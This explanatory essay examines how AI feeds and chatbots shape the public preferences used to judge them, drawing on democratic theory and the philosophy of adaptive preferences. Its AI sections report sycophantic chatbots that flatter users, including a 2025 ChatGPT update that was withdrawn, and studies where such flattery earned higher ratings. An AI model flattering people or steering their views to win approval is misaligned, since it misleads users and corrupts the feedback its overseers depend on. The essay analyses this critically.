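# When AI Systems Shape the Public Preferences They Are Judged By

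## What the circularity is

One way to judge whether AI systems serve a society is to ask its members what they want and compare their answers with what the systems do. This method is circular because recommendation feeds, chatbots and writing assistants also affect what people want, so the answers may partly reflect the influence of the systems being judged.

Suppose a city wants to know whether the AI systems it relies on serve its residents. It has redrawn its bus network with planning software, a chatbot on its website answers questions about the change, and most of the local debate takes place in social media feeds ranked by an algorithm. The council commissions a fair poll, in which seventy percent of residents approve of the new network and about as many say the chatbot serves them well. But most of these residents had no view on bus routes a year ago, and what they now know about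 the old network, the alternatives and the costs came from the chatbot and the feeds. The poll result would look the same whether the systems satisfied residents' preferences or shaped those preferences.

The circle has four steps:

1. The system acts. The chatbot answers thousands of questions about the buses, mostly by explaining how much faster the average journey will be.
2. People's information and options change. Residents hear a lot about journey times and little about the estates that lose a stop. Once a route closes, some of its passengers buy cars.
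3. Their preferences change. More of them want the new network.
4. Somebody uses those preferences to judge the system.

The second step can happen through ordinary technology. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that social media and video networks have overtaken television news and publishers' own sites as the most widely used way of getting news. Chatbots are still a minor source. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the same survey found that 10% of respondents use them for news each week, up from 7%. Experiments differ on how far any of this moves political attitudes.

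The *democratic will* is what a society's citizens collectively want, as expressed in votes, polls or deliberation, when used as a standard for judging institutions or AI systems. A *preference-based benchmark* is any test that scores an AI system by how well its behaviour matches what people want or approve of, such as the council's poll or a thumbs-up button. A preference is *endogenous* when the system being judged has helped to cause it.

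### A causal loop and an evaluative circle

The first three steps are common and often harmless. A restaurant's menu, for example, shapes the tastes of its regulars, whose orders then shape the menu in a causal loop. Some institutions set out to change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give moral education and public health work on smoking as examples. They regard influence from AI systems as equally natural, unavoidable, and not bad in itself.

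The loop makes the evaluation circular at the fourth step, when somebody treats the changed preferences as outside evidence about the system that changed them. The verdict then loses independence, and how much it loses depends on how likely the approval would have been if the system had served residents badly. If a well-served city and a badly served one would both report seventy percent approval after a year with the chatbot, the poll can't distinguish between them. If the badly served city would report forty percent, the poll still provides a good deal of information, even though the chatbot changed opinion in both places. The circularity is therefore a matter of degree, and evidence that the system influenced preferences does not establish how severe it is.

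A circular verdict can still be true, since the new bus network may be excellent. For a verdict to be circular, the influence has to affect the preference being measured. A feed that changes someone's taste in music doesn't affect the bus poll, but a chatbot that candidly listed every lost stop might, even if it lowered its own score.

Polling more residents does not help. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, holds that a majority of many voters is more reliable than any one of them, provided that each is more likely to be right than wrong and that their errors are independent. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that when many people rely on a few similar models, their agreement can come from the models' built-in leanings instead of from shared evidence. The paper concedes that voters were never fully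 independent, since they watched the same news, but argues that AI assistants reach into more of the day than television did, and do so in private, where no rival outlet can contest an error. The point about privacy seems stronger. The worry is older than AI, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom called it "circularity" when he wrote about business and voters.

### Beliefs, preferences and standards

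"Influence" covers several kinds of change, and they affect a poll differently. The chatbot may change what residents *believe*, for example by convincing them that the old route 12 ran nearly empty. It may change which policy they *prefer*, for example from the old network to the new one. Or it may change the *standard* they use to judge any network, so that people who used to ask whether everyone lives near a stop now ask how long the average journey takes.

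*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in its study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to think that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or it might leave the person's factual beliefs alone but press them towards the view that economic need outranks environmental protection. In a third case, which the bus example does not cover, the person knows the facts and values the forest but has no time, so they ask an assistant to draft a public comment, and the draft fails to express their position. An authority that counted such comments would misread public opinion even though it had not changed.

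The distinction matters because beliefs can be checked against outside evidence. The city has passenger counts for route 12, and a resident who learns the true count can revise a preference that rested on a false one. If the chatbot's figure was right, the resident's preference changed because they learned something true, and the later poll reflects a better-informed view. Repetition or emphasis can also shift policy preferences without creating any new belief, but a pollster can still ask whether the new preference fits the resident's own standards.

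Changed standards cannot be checked in the same way. A resident who has come to care about average journey time will still approve of the new network with full information and after honest thought. Whether something has gone wrong then depends on which standard is better, and counting approvals cannot settle that.

In practice the changes mix. An assistant that talks only about journey times conveys true beliefs, but it also conveys a standard by what it leaves out. Kanwal and Tran separate the two in their mathematical model, with one variable for beliefs about the world and another for preferences, which they divide into layers from momentary wants to lasting values. An analyst can't observe either variable directly and has to infer both from what people do and say, which the system has been influencing.

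### How feeds and chatbots learn from approval

The circle would matter less if approval played no part in how these systems develop. In fact companies build it into the training.

A recommendation feed selects posts for each user and puts them in order. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, describes the procedure: the system gathers available posts, predicts from the user's past behaviour how the user will respond to each, and ranks them accordingly. The predictions include how long someone will look at a post and whether they will like or share it. X works along similar lines. According to the trade publication PPC Land, code that the company released in January 2026 estimates the probability of 15 different reactions and combines them with weights, roughly

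$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{like}) + w_2 P(\text{reply}) + w_3 P(\text{repost}) + \dots$$

with blocks, mutes and reports as negative signals. What the user then does becomes data for later predictions. Clicks are not the whole of it. Meta also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time", and gives long-term value as its aim. But the people who answer those surveys have been reading the feed too.

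A chatbot starts as a model trained on a very large body of text. People then compare or rate its answers, and engineers train a second model to predict those ratings. This second model serves as the reward function, the rule that scores the chatbot's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now also use methods such as written principles and checks for correctness, though human feedback remains central, as Sharma and colleagues note. Sometimes that feedback comes directly from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart emoji that users attach to its answers, a signal chosen partly because it correlates with users returning.

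OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where this went wrong. In April 2025 the company released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update, and it said that launching it had been a mistake. OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the problem and that user feedback probably amplified it.

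That episode shows approval rewarding the wrong behaviour, but not that the approving users had themselves changed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence of such a change. In its experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which readily affirmed them, or a version that did not. After eight rounds, people who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The experiment does not establish whether the change in their judgement caused the higher ratings, since people may enjoy affirmation whatever it does to their judgement.

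Ratings can be a poor guide to quality without any sign that the system has changed the opinions of the people rating it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. On a separate test of truthfulness under pressure from a user, the version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Participants nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. How often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, though with around fifty people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

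The most suggestive evidence on whether AI systems influence the people who judge them comes from Sharma and colleagues. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million Claude conversations they studied had severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, the most common severe form of distortion they looked for. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users acted on the chatbot's advice or wording, often with regret afterwards, were rated well below average, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs were rated above it. The ratings therefore reflected harm that users could recognize, but not harm that consisted of holding a false belief without realizing it. These are observational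 data from users who chose to leave a rating, so they cannot show how the same people would have rated a different answer.

### Why the public's wants appeal as a standard

One reason to still use what people want as the standard is the number of systems involved. Traditional work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, concerns one AI and one person's intent. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) contrasts this with the problem of aligning a whole society of agents. The city in the example has planning software from one firm, a chatbot from another and feeds from several more. These systems share no single goal, and no one person's intentions could serve as a check on all of them. But each system, and their combined effect, can be judged by what residents want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment in this broad way, as the degree to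 which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and applies the definition to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI.

The other attraction is legitimacy, because a council that follows its residents does not have to impose its own view of the good life. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that the choice of whose values should govern AI is not purely technical and should be made democratically. Because public attitudes change, it calls for regular consultation, for example by voting. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes turning "the will of the people" into technical constraints. It cites an Anthropic experiment with principles written by the public and an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams across twelve countries to explore public participation.

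Regular consultation keeps the benchmark current, but each round also includes whatever influence the systems have had on people's preferences since the last one. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and answer that one can still analyse how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That may be so, but welfare is a different standard from what people want, and someone has to define it.

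Banning influence would not solve the problem. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats separating beneficial from harmful influence as the central difficulty, and Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* warns that rewarding models for leaving views unchanged could lead them to obstruct people who want to change their minds. The council therefore cannot dismiss its seventy percent figure merely because the chatbot influenced it. It needs to know whether a preference-based benchmark can still distinguish a system that serves people from one that has changed their preferences, and what further evidence it would need if the poll alone is not enough.

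## Earlier arguments that the public will is manufactured

Long before chatbots, governments and large companies helped form the opinions of the public they answered to. After the First World War, Captain Peter Wright, an official of the Allies' Supreme War Council, described how publicists had hidden generals' failures and invented successes for them. The resulting public support made even incompetent commanders almost impossible to remove, and Wright added that the generals came to believe the publicity themselves. The American journalist Walter Lippmann quoted him at length in *Public Opinion* (1922), the book from which later writers took the phrase "the manufacture of consent".

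A *manufactured will* is public opinion that comes from the people who are supposed to answer to it. Lippmann argued that modern governments can produce one because citizens know their own street and workplace at first hand but know foreign policy and railway finance only from reports. On such subjects they have a general feeling, for example that prices are too high or that another country is unfriendly, which does not single out a policy. A leader can therefore attach a wide range of programmes to that feeling, provided that each has some connection to it in words or emotion.

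Leaders also control much of the public's access to the facts. Every official has to decide what to release, so every official is "in some degree a censor". Lippmann thought all this was very old, but that psychological research and modern communications had recently turned persuasion from a rule of thumb into a method.

He did not think leaders could produce any opinion they liked. A government may persuade the country that higher freight rates will rescue the railways, but the plan will fail if it pushes prices beyond what customers will pay. French soldiers in 1917 had seen enough of the war to judge their commanders by their own suffering, and some mutinied. Leaders can manufacture consent most safely where a policy's effects are distant, delayed or hidden.

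Lippmann accepted that leaders sometimes have to act without real consent, above all in war. But he also hoped that expert measurement and reporting would one day let an amateur make a worthwhile choice about distant events, which depends on reporters whom the leaders do not control. He is still often taken for an advocate of manufacturing consent. Noam Chomsky (1991), in *Deterring Democracy*, counts him among the "intelligent minorities" who see managing opinion as their job, and quotes him as writing that the manufacture of consent had become "a self-conscious art", but Lippmann was describing persuasion.

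### Schumpeter's comparison with advertising

The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), argued that persuasion should work better in politics than in shops. Advertisers do influence their customers, but they can't keep a bad cigarette selling forever, because people who try it can buy something else next time. It is harder for people to learn from experience about a tariff or a war, because the effects are slow and hard to trace and nobody can try the alternative first. They also have little reason to study the question, since each is only one voter in a whole nation, and Schumpeter thought the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge.

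Schumpeter argued that groups with an interest in the outcome can shape public opinion by repeating assertions, selecting facts and building up associations. To the extent that they do, he concluded, "the will of the people is the product and not the motive power" of politics. He exempted many issues from this conclusion. Voters have definite views on payments and duties that affect their own income, and a grocer can hold a sensible opinion on street cleaning. He also granted that the public often reaches shrewd conclusions given time, but replied that history consists of short runs, and the damage may be done before the public reaches them.

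He had more trouble distinguishing a genuine will from a manufactured one, which he tried to do in a footnote. Genuine wants, he wrote, also come from people's surroundings, including past propaganda. He admitted that the line is hard to draw and appealed to common sense. In the main text, he gave the example of shoes, which people may want partly because shoemakers once campaigned for them, even though the want is now real. His examples mostly use experience as the test, so that a want counts as genuine if it has survived repeated trial, wherever it came from.

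He went on to redefine democracy as a competition between leaders for votes, which later writers defended as a way of removing bad governments. Competition also suggests a reply to his own argument, and Jack Walker's *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966) describes the version that many American political scientists then accepted. Leaders do create opinions, but rivals constantly challenge them, so citizens hear conflicting accounts and no single group can easily "engineer consent". Walker objected that the theory treated citizens' passivity as natural, and even useful, instead of asking why they were passive.

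A simple example shows how competing influences can cancel. Suppose that in the city with the new bus network, the bus operator's campaign raises support for the network by six percentage points and a campaign by taxi firms lowers it by five. The poll moves by only one point, so the council can more or less ignore both campaigns. The effects cancel only if the campaigns push in opposite directions with similar strength.

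A book summarized on Cambridge University Press's blog argues that most people choose a party or leader first and then adopt that side's policy views. American Republicans, for example, had historically supported free trade but moved towards protectionism after Donald Trump campaigned for it in 2016. If a rival leader's followers move the other way, the two shifts may largely cancel out in a national poll, even though many of the people polled have taken their view from somebody who wants their vote.

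In *The Rational Public* (1992), the American political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro questioned whether the public is so easy to move. They collected 1,128 survey questions about policy that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of these, opinion never changed by as much as six percentage points, roughly the change needed to rule out sampling error. When it did change, it usually changed by a small amount, and in ways that made sense given events and new information.

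This is good evidence against the view that any clever campaign can reverse public opinion, but much weaker evidence against a steady influence, because opinion would also be stable if the same groups had repeated the same message for forty years. And people can respond sensibly only to events they hear about. Page and Shapiro accepted this, and they took seriously the possibility that officials and the media sometimes mislead a public that is reasoning well.

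### Lindblom on business and the largest questions

Charles Lindblom's theory predicts that opinion will be stable and that the most powerful persuaders will agree with one another, so neither reply weakens it much. Lindblom, who taught politics and economics at Yale, spent much of his career defending pluralism, the view that many groups bargain over policy and none dominates. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business was an exception.

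A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books distinguishes three kinds of business power in Lindblom's book. Executives decide where to build plants, what technology to use and how to organize work, with little say from consumers. Because governments need companies to invest and hire, executives can also extract favours by threatening to do less of both. Companies also spend money on politics, including advertising and educational material that promotes free enterprise. The reviewer notes that Mobil Oil paid for a newspaper advertisement attacking Lindblom's arguments.

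The threat to stop investing changes what governments do, whatever citizens want. The spending on persuasion changes what citizens want, and it is this that Lindblom called *circularity*. His reasoning has four steps:

1. In a democracy, citizens are supposed to control business through the governments they elect.
2. They exercise that control by voting for what they want.
3. Business has far more money and organization than any other group for influencing what they want.
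4. The wants that are supposed to control business therefore come partly from business.

The encyclopedia article *Charles E. Lindblom* quotes Lindblom's view that citizens end up "persuaded to ask from elites only what elites wish to give them".

He thought the effect was strongest on what he called the grand issues, such as whether large enterprises should be private, how much autonomy a corporation should have, and how a society should divide its wealth. On smaller questions, companies argue with one another in public. Steelmakers may want a tariff that carmakers oppose, for example, and voters hear both sides. Companies mostly agree on the grand issues, and they can get their way if nobody debates them.

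The bus operator and the taxi firms disagree about the new network, so their campaigns nearly cancel. But both would lose from a plan to make public transport free and pay for it with a tax on local companies. If one campaign lowers support for that plan by four points and the other by three, support falls by seven. More probably, the plan never gets far enough for anyone to campaign against it, and the council leaves it out of the poll. The seventy percent who approve of the new network were choosing between two networks that charge fares. Page and Shapiro's evidence has the same gap, since pollsters mostly repeat questions about issues already on the agenda.

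Lindblom restated the argument in a 2000 interview, published by Social Science Works as *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality*. He said that companies and politicians do not take part in a healthy competition of ideas, because their messages overlap and drown out everyone else's. He thought this required no conspiracy, since elites have always taught respect for hierarchy and suspicion of equality, and they come to believe what they teach. Later researchers have tried to trace the agenda effect in particular firms. *Beyond formal politics*, a case study of the asset manager BlackRock, describes how a company's public communication can influence which topics people recognize as political problems.

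Lindblom's most interesting evidence for circularity is that every liberal democracy had a market economy, and none had tried to combine free elections with central planning. He suspected that people would have disagreed more if they had been thinking freely. But the agreement has other possible causes. The New York Review's critic traces the link between democracy and markets to a long defence of personal liberty against the state, and by 1977 voters could also see how governments with planned economies treated their citizens. In the interview, Lindblom also argued that how widely people accept the message shows how effective it is. That inference seems too quick to me, since people would accept the message just as widely if they had good reasons to agree with it.

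Some conservative critics attacked the mechanism in Lindblom's theory. They said he confused business, which employs most American workers, with a small group of top executives, and never properly explained how those executives shaped everyone else's thinking. This objection has some force, because spending money on persuasion does not necessarily change minds. Others rejected the theory's democratic standard. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Robert Hessen, who edited a 1981 collection of replies to Lindblom, objects that a majority which may decide everything is as much a dictator as Mao. If Hessen is right, even a will that nobody had manufactured would have no authority over private economic decisions. His objection limits what the public may decide but leaves open where its will comes from.

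From the left, John Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, complained that Lindblom deplored the results of the American system while defending the gradual methods that kept it going. Lindblom's theory does make gradual reform awkward, because each small step needs the approval of citizens whose wants business has helped to form. Lindblom would have barred companies from political persuasion altogether, arguing that they have no vote and do not need a political voice to trade. More modestly, he also wondered whether a small group of active citizens might be enough, just as the roughly five percent of shoppers who watch prices keep them down for everybody.

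### Why a free press may not break the circle

Newspapers and broadcasters could in principle put the missing questions back on the agenda. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) that the American media mostly fail to, and that no censor is needed to explain it. They described five filters through which news has to pass:

- Large, profit-seeking companies own the main outlets.
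- The outlets depend on advertisers for income.
- Reporters rely on governments, businesses and approved experts for a cheap and steady supply of news.
- Powerful groups punish unwelcome coverage with complaints, lawsuits and campaigns, which Herman and Chomsky called "flak".
- Anticommunism marks out some views as disloyal.

Herman and Chomsky tested their propaganda model by comparing coverage of similar events. American media gave far more attention to a priest murdered by Polish police in 1984 than to the many clergy killed in Latin American states that Washington supported. The model's filters would explain why competition between newspapers does not cancel their leanings, since newspapers with the same kinds of owners, advertisers and sources tend to lean the same way. The comparisons support the claim that information was skewed, but they do not show how this affected the public will,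 because they measure what the media published rather than what readers came to believe or want.

### Disch's objection

The political theorist Lisa Disch rejects the idea, implied by the word "manufactured", that a public will could exist without anyone making it. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) starts from research showing that people form political preferences in response to what parties and leaders tell them. Many scholars took these findings as bad news about citizens. Disch instead faults the scholars' expectation that representatives should respond to preferences that already exist. She argues that representation helps create both the group being represented and its demands.

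The residents who lost a bus stop, for example, live on scattered estates, and most have never met. They become "the cut-off estates", with a shared grievance and a demand for a shuttle service, when a councillor starts to speak for them. It would be odd to dismiss the demand as manufactured just because the councillor helped to form it. If all political preferences arise like this, a preference is not defective merely because someone shaped it. Schumpeter concedes much of this in his footnote on genuine wants, and the philosopher Jon Elster's contrast between politics that adds up preferences and politics that transforms them is also compatible with it.

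Disch still needs a way to distinguish the councillor from the wartime publicist. She calls her standard *reflexivity*. A system of representation is more democratic the more it prompts people to object to what others say and do in their name and makes representatives respond. The councillor meets this standard if the residents can tell her they would rather have the old stop back than a shuttle, and if a rival can take up their case. The publicist fails it because he works by hiding the facts that would have led people to object.

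Objections are preferences too, however, so a company or government that is good at forming wants will also be good at preventing complaints. Silence may then mean either that people are satisfied or that the organization has prevented their complaints. Lindblom's grand issues are the ones on which hardly anybody objects. Disch could answer that reflexivity concerns the whole system, and that an observer can check whether rival organizations exist, whether they can reach people and whether anyone has to reply to them, without asking citizens if they are content. This is better than counting approvals, but it does not establish how much opposition is enough, and it reveals little about whether the claims people argue from are true. People in two cities could argue about their buses equally freely while those in one city relied on false passenger counts.

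### What carries over to AI systems

Lippmann's officials had power because few people stood between citizens and distant events. The same seems true now, since a few companies supply the feeds and chatbots that most people use. But even two suppliers could cancel each other's influence if they leaned in opposite directions, so Lindblom's condition that the suppliers agree matters more. Models trained on similar text and similar approval signals may well agree, and researchers can test this by asking them all the same questions. Useful questions would include ones that usually stay off the agenda, because agreement on routine matters would reveal little.

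These theories have no close precedent for the privacy of a chatbot's messages. In the closing paragraphs of *Politics and Markets*, which the blog Whereof One Can Speak (2020) reproduces, Lindblom worries that one corporate voice on television can reach more minds in an evening than speakers on all the world's platforms reached in centuries. But opponents can hear a broadcast and reply to it, which they cannot do with a chatbot's private answers. Privacy also makes Disch's standard harder to meet, because people who might object together have no way of knowing that they heard the same thing. On the other hand, a resident can ask a chatbot for the opposing case, which no viewer could ask of a television. A good answer would bring her closer to Lippmann's well-informed amateur than any newspaper of 1922 could.

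Schumpeter's groups could be anybody with a cause, and the opinions they produced could be about anything. Lindblom's claim is narrower, because his persuaders are also the ones being judged. It therefore fits the AI case better, but only where a system affects the preferences by which people judge that system or its maker. Another difference is that Mobil knowingly paid for persuasion, whereas a chatbot trained on approval may drift towards whatever raises approval without anyone planning it. Lindblom's ban on corporate persuasion would not cover this unplanned drift.

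Schumpeter's point about experience implies that the residents' approval of the new buses in the council's poll should count for more than their approval of the chatbot. Residents who wait for the buses every morning learn something about the network independently of the chatbot, and Schumpeter trusted ordinary judgment on subjects such as local services. Their approval of the buses therefore counts for a good deal, at least once they have used them for a while. But hardly anything in their daily lives would show them that the chatbot had left out a cheaper plan or given them a slanted account of what the old network cost.

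## Adaptive preferences and what makes a preference one's own

Residents' daily experience of the buses is a check on the chatbot only if their wants hold steady while they gain it, and their wants may change. A resident who has lost her stop may come to approve of the new network because she can no longer have the old one, without anybody persuading her. Her approval would then be an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms by adjusting her wants to what seems available. The term comes from Jon Elster, who asked in *Sour Grapes* (1983) why a society should judge itself by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants depend on what it has already made available.

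### The fox and the grapes

Elster was criticizing social choice theory, which studies rules for turning many people's preferences into a single ranking for society. His *The Market and the Forum* (1986) sets out the theory's usual assumptions. Theorists begin with a fixed group of people and a fixed list of options. Each person ranks the options consistently, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Among other conditions, the rule must rank A above B if everybody prefers A to B, and it must not let any single person dictate the result. Theorists also assume that people's preferences stay the same throughout the political process and do not depend on which options are available.

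The fox in the fable is a counterexample to this last assumption. He cannot reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour. Judged by his preferences, he loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his dislike can hardly justify keeping them from him. Similarly, the council can't defend closing a stop because its former users no longer miss it, if they stopped missing it because it closed.

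Elster's earlier essay *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982) applies the same problem to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people in pre-industrial Britain preferred their own way of life to an industrial one, and people in industrial Britain preferred theirs. Write $x$ for the pre-industrial society, $y$ for the industrial one, and $P_x$ and $P_y$ for "is preferred to" among people living in each. Then

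$$x \; P_x \; y \qquad \text{but} \qquad y \; P_y \; x.$$

These rankings alone cannot show whether the change was good. Elster thought that comparing how satisfied people were in each society could give the wrong answer. People may have been more content before industrialization because they had learned to want very little, and he believed that escaping such resignation can be worth some loss of contentment.

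The bus poll has the same form if residents preferred the old network when they had it and now prefer the new one. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit and people will be satisfied whatever anybody does. Such people would approve of any bus network in a poll.

Adaptation can also make a good system look worse. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration about promotion in services where promotion was more likely. The usual explanation is that frequent promotions raised soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests instead that soldiers with poor prospects had resigned themselves to their rank, while those with better prospects had stopped doing so. If he is right, a city that begins to reopen stops may receive more complaints than one that never does.

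### Elster's missing definition

Elster argues that the fox's preference lacks *autonomy*, which depends on how a preference arose rather than on what is preferred. Someone may come to want good things only by copying the neighbours, and Elster could not rule out that a person might be autonomously spiteful.

In 1982 Elster wrote of a criterion for autonomous wants, "This I cannot provide", and he still had no positive account in *The Market and the Forum*. Instead, he suggested that autonomy is to desires what good judgement is to beliefs. Someone with good judgement weighs scattered evidence without giving any of it undue importance. Elster called it "singularly unhelpful" to explain autonomous preferences as those that no irrelevant cause has shaped, and he added a list of such causes. People may adapt to what is possible or react against it, copy others or insist on being different, and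 cling to habit or crave novelty.

Autonomous preferences are then those that remain after we remove every preference with a cause on the list, which makes autonomy, in Elster's words, a "mere residual". Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why a cause belongs on the list. This matters for AI because Elster's list does not mention feeds that rank posts by predicted reactions, and without a principle behind the list we cannot say whether to add them.

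Elster distinguished adaptation from other processes that look like it. Suppose someone fails to get a promotion. If he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he has misread the situation through wishful thinking. If he decides that the promotion was never worth having, he has adapted. If he deliberately sets out to enjoy the free time his present job allows, he is doing what Elster calls *character planning*, which Elster did not object to.

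He also proposed two tests that detect adaptation without defining autonomy:

- **Freedom to do otherwise.** If a person wants something, and knows that she is free to have it and free to do without it, then necessity did not produce her want. Some other bad cause still might have.
- **No reversal.** Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be a person's preferences before and after a change in the options. There should be no pair of options $a$ and $b$ with $a\,P_1\,b$ and $b\,P_2\,a$. A preference may fade into indifference when an option disappears, but it should not flip.

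The second test would also pick out people who had simply learned something, so Elster needed a way to tell learning from adaptation. He considered a farm labourer who does not want to move to the city, moves anyway, and then prefers it. The labourer may have learned what city life is like or just got used to it. If he moved back to the countryside and his old preference returned, that would suggest he had only got used to the city, because moving back does not usually undo what people have learned. Elster admitted that this check is imperfect, since an addiction can be as hard to reverse as learning.

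### Tests based on how a preference arose

Every preference has causes. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) begins by granting that no one is self-made and that everyone's values come from a long series of influences. Colburn makes a similar point about Elster's contrast between adaptation and character planning. The fault in the fox's preference can't be that it has a cause, because a deliberate plan has causes too. Nor can it be that the process was unconscious, since hunger also arises unconsciously and nobody thinks hunger is a failure of autonomy. A useful test therefore has to identify which causes undermine autonomy.

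Christman left that largely to the person who has the preference. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. A desire is a person's own if:

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection accounts for this lack of resistance; and
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

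In a later version, a desire is a person's own only if she does not feel alienated from it when she considers how it arose. The fox would probably fail this test, because he would have trouble going on despising the grapes if somebody convinced him that he despised them only because they hung too high.

Tests of this kind rely on the person's own verdict, which may come from the same influence as the preference. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. If her considered disapproval determines which desires are her own, then her wish not to wash the dishes is not hers, which seems backwards. Christman warns, in a footnote about a rival theory, that conditioning can be severe enough to make people identify with a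 desire even after they learn its source. His second condition is meant to exclude such cases, but somebody then has to decide which influences inhibit reflection, and the person herself may be unable to.

*Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes a harder case, in which two people have exactly the same beliefs, values and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while a team of brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. If asked today whether they accept their values, both would give the same answer, because their minds are the same. Weimer concludes that only a test of how they actually came to have their values can tell them apart.

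Mele proposed such a test. As Weimer reports it, a value is not authentically a person's own if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, she is practically unable to give it up. These capacities include assessing her values, revising them, and accepting new ones after informed reflection. The ability to give a value up matters because acquiring it in the right way is not always enough. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can no longer control or get rid of the desire she chose to develop.

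Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve *covert influence*, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. This gives him the distinction Elster wanted. What changes the fox's preference works only while he is unaware of it, whereas someone who plans her own character knows why her wants are changing.

### Khader's test and the risk of insult

Serene Khader, who writes about women in poor countries, thinks it is a mistake to look for the fault in how people's minds work. She instead defines adaptive preferences as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't support it, and that they might give up after scrutinizing them and experiencing better conditions (quoted in Ann Cudd's review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*). On this definition, it doesn't matter whether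 the process was unconscious or whether the person disparages what she can't have, as the fox does.

Khader's reason is partly practical. In her chapter *Adaptive preferences*, she argues that describing deprived people's preferences as failures of autonomy makes it easy to dismiss what those people say. Observers are also prone to see such failures where there are none. A woman who risks infection with HIV rather than anger her husband may care about her health as much as anyone, but have judged that losing his income and protection would be worse. In other cases, observers mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

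Cudd finds these warnings useful but thinks Khader draws the wrong conclusion from them. Telling people that their preferences are not autonomous may be insulting or unhelpful, but that does not make the preferences autonomous. Cudd also asks why we should call a preference adaptive when a person is only making the best of bad options, since in that case nothing is wrong with the preference itself.

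Khader's test also requires an account of flourishing, which she keeps vague and minimal and expects outsiders to work out with the people concerned. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, doubts that this avoids the insult. She mainly criticizes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who ties adaptive preferences to a list of central human capabilities, but she thinks the criticism applies to Khader too. She argues that a government with an official list of goods, even if it forces nobody to pursue them, refuses to recognize the value of preferences that conflict with them. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, therefore applies the requirement to people's options instead of their preferences, so that if someone had adequate options, what she ended up preferring does not count against her.

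Other feminist philosophers share the worry about insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Uma Narayan's work on a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. The women know that this limits their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating them as "dupes of patriarchy". She would count any choice as autonomous if a normal adult without serious impairment makes it free of outright coercion. That rule sensibly limits what a state may force on people, but it would not help the council much, because nearly every answer to its poll would count as autonomous.

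The council can question a contented former passenger's answer as evidence without telling her that she is wrong about her own life or making her take the bus. It only has to ask whether she would have been equally content with a bad decision. Elster gives a reason why other residents may also ask this. Unlike a shopper's choice, which mostly affects the shopper, a citizen's preference helps decide what happens to other people, who can reasonably object if it arose in a faulty way.

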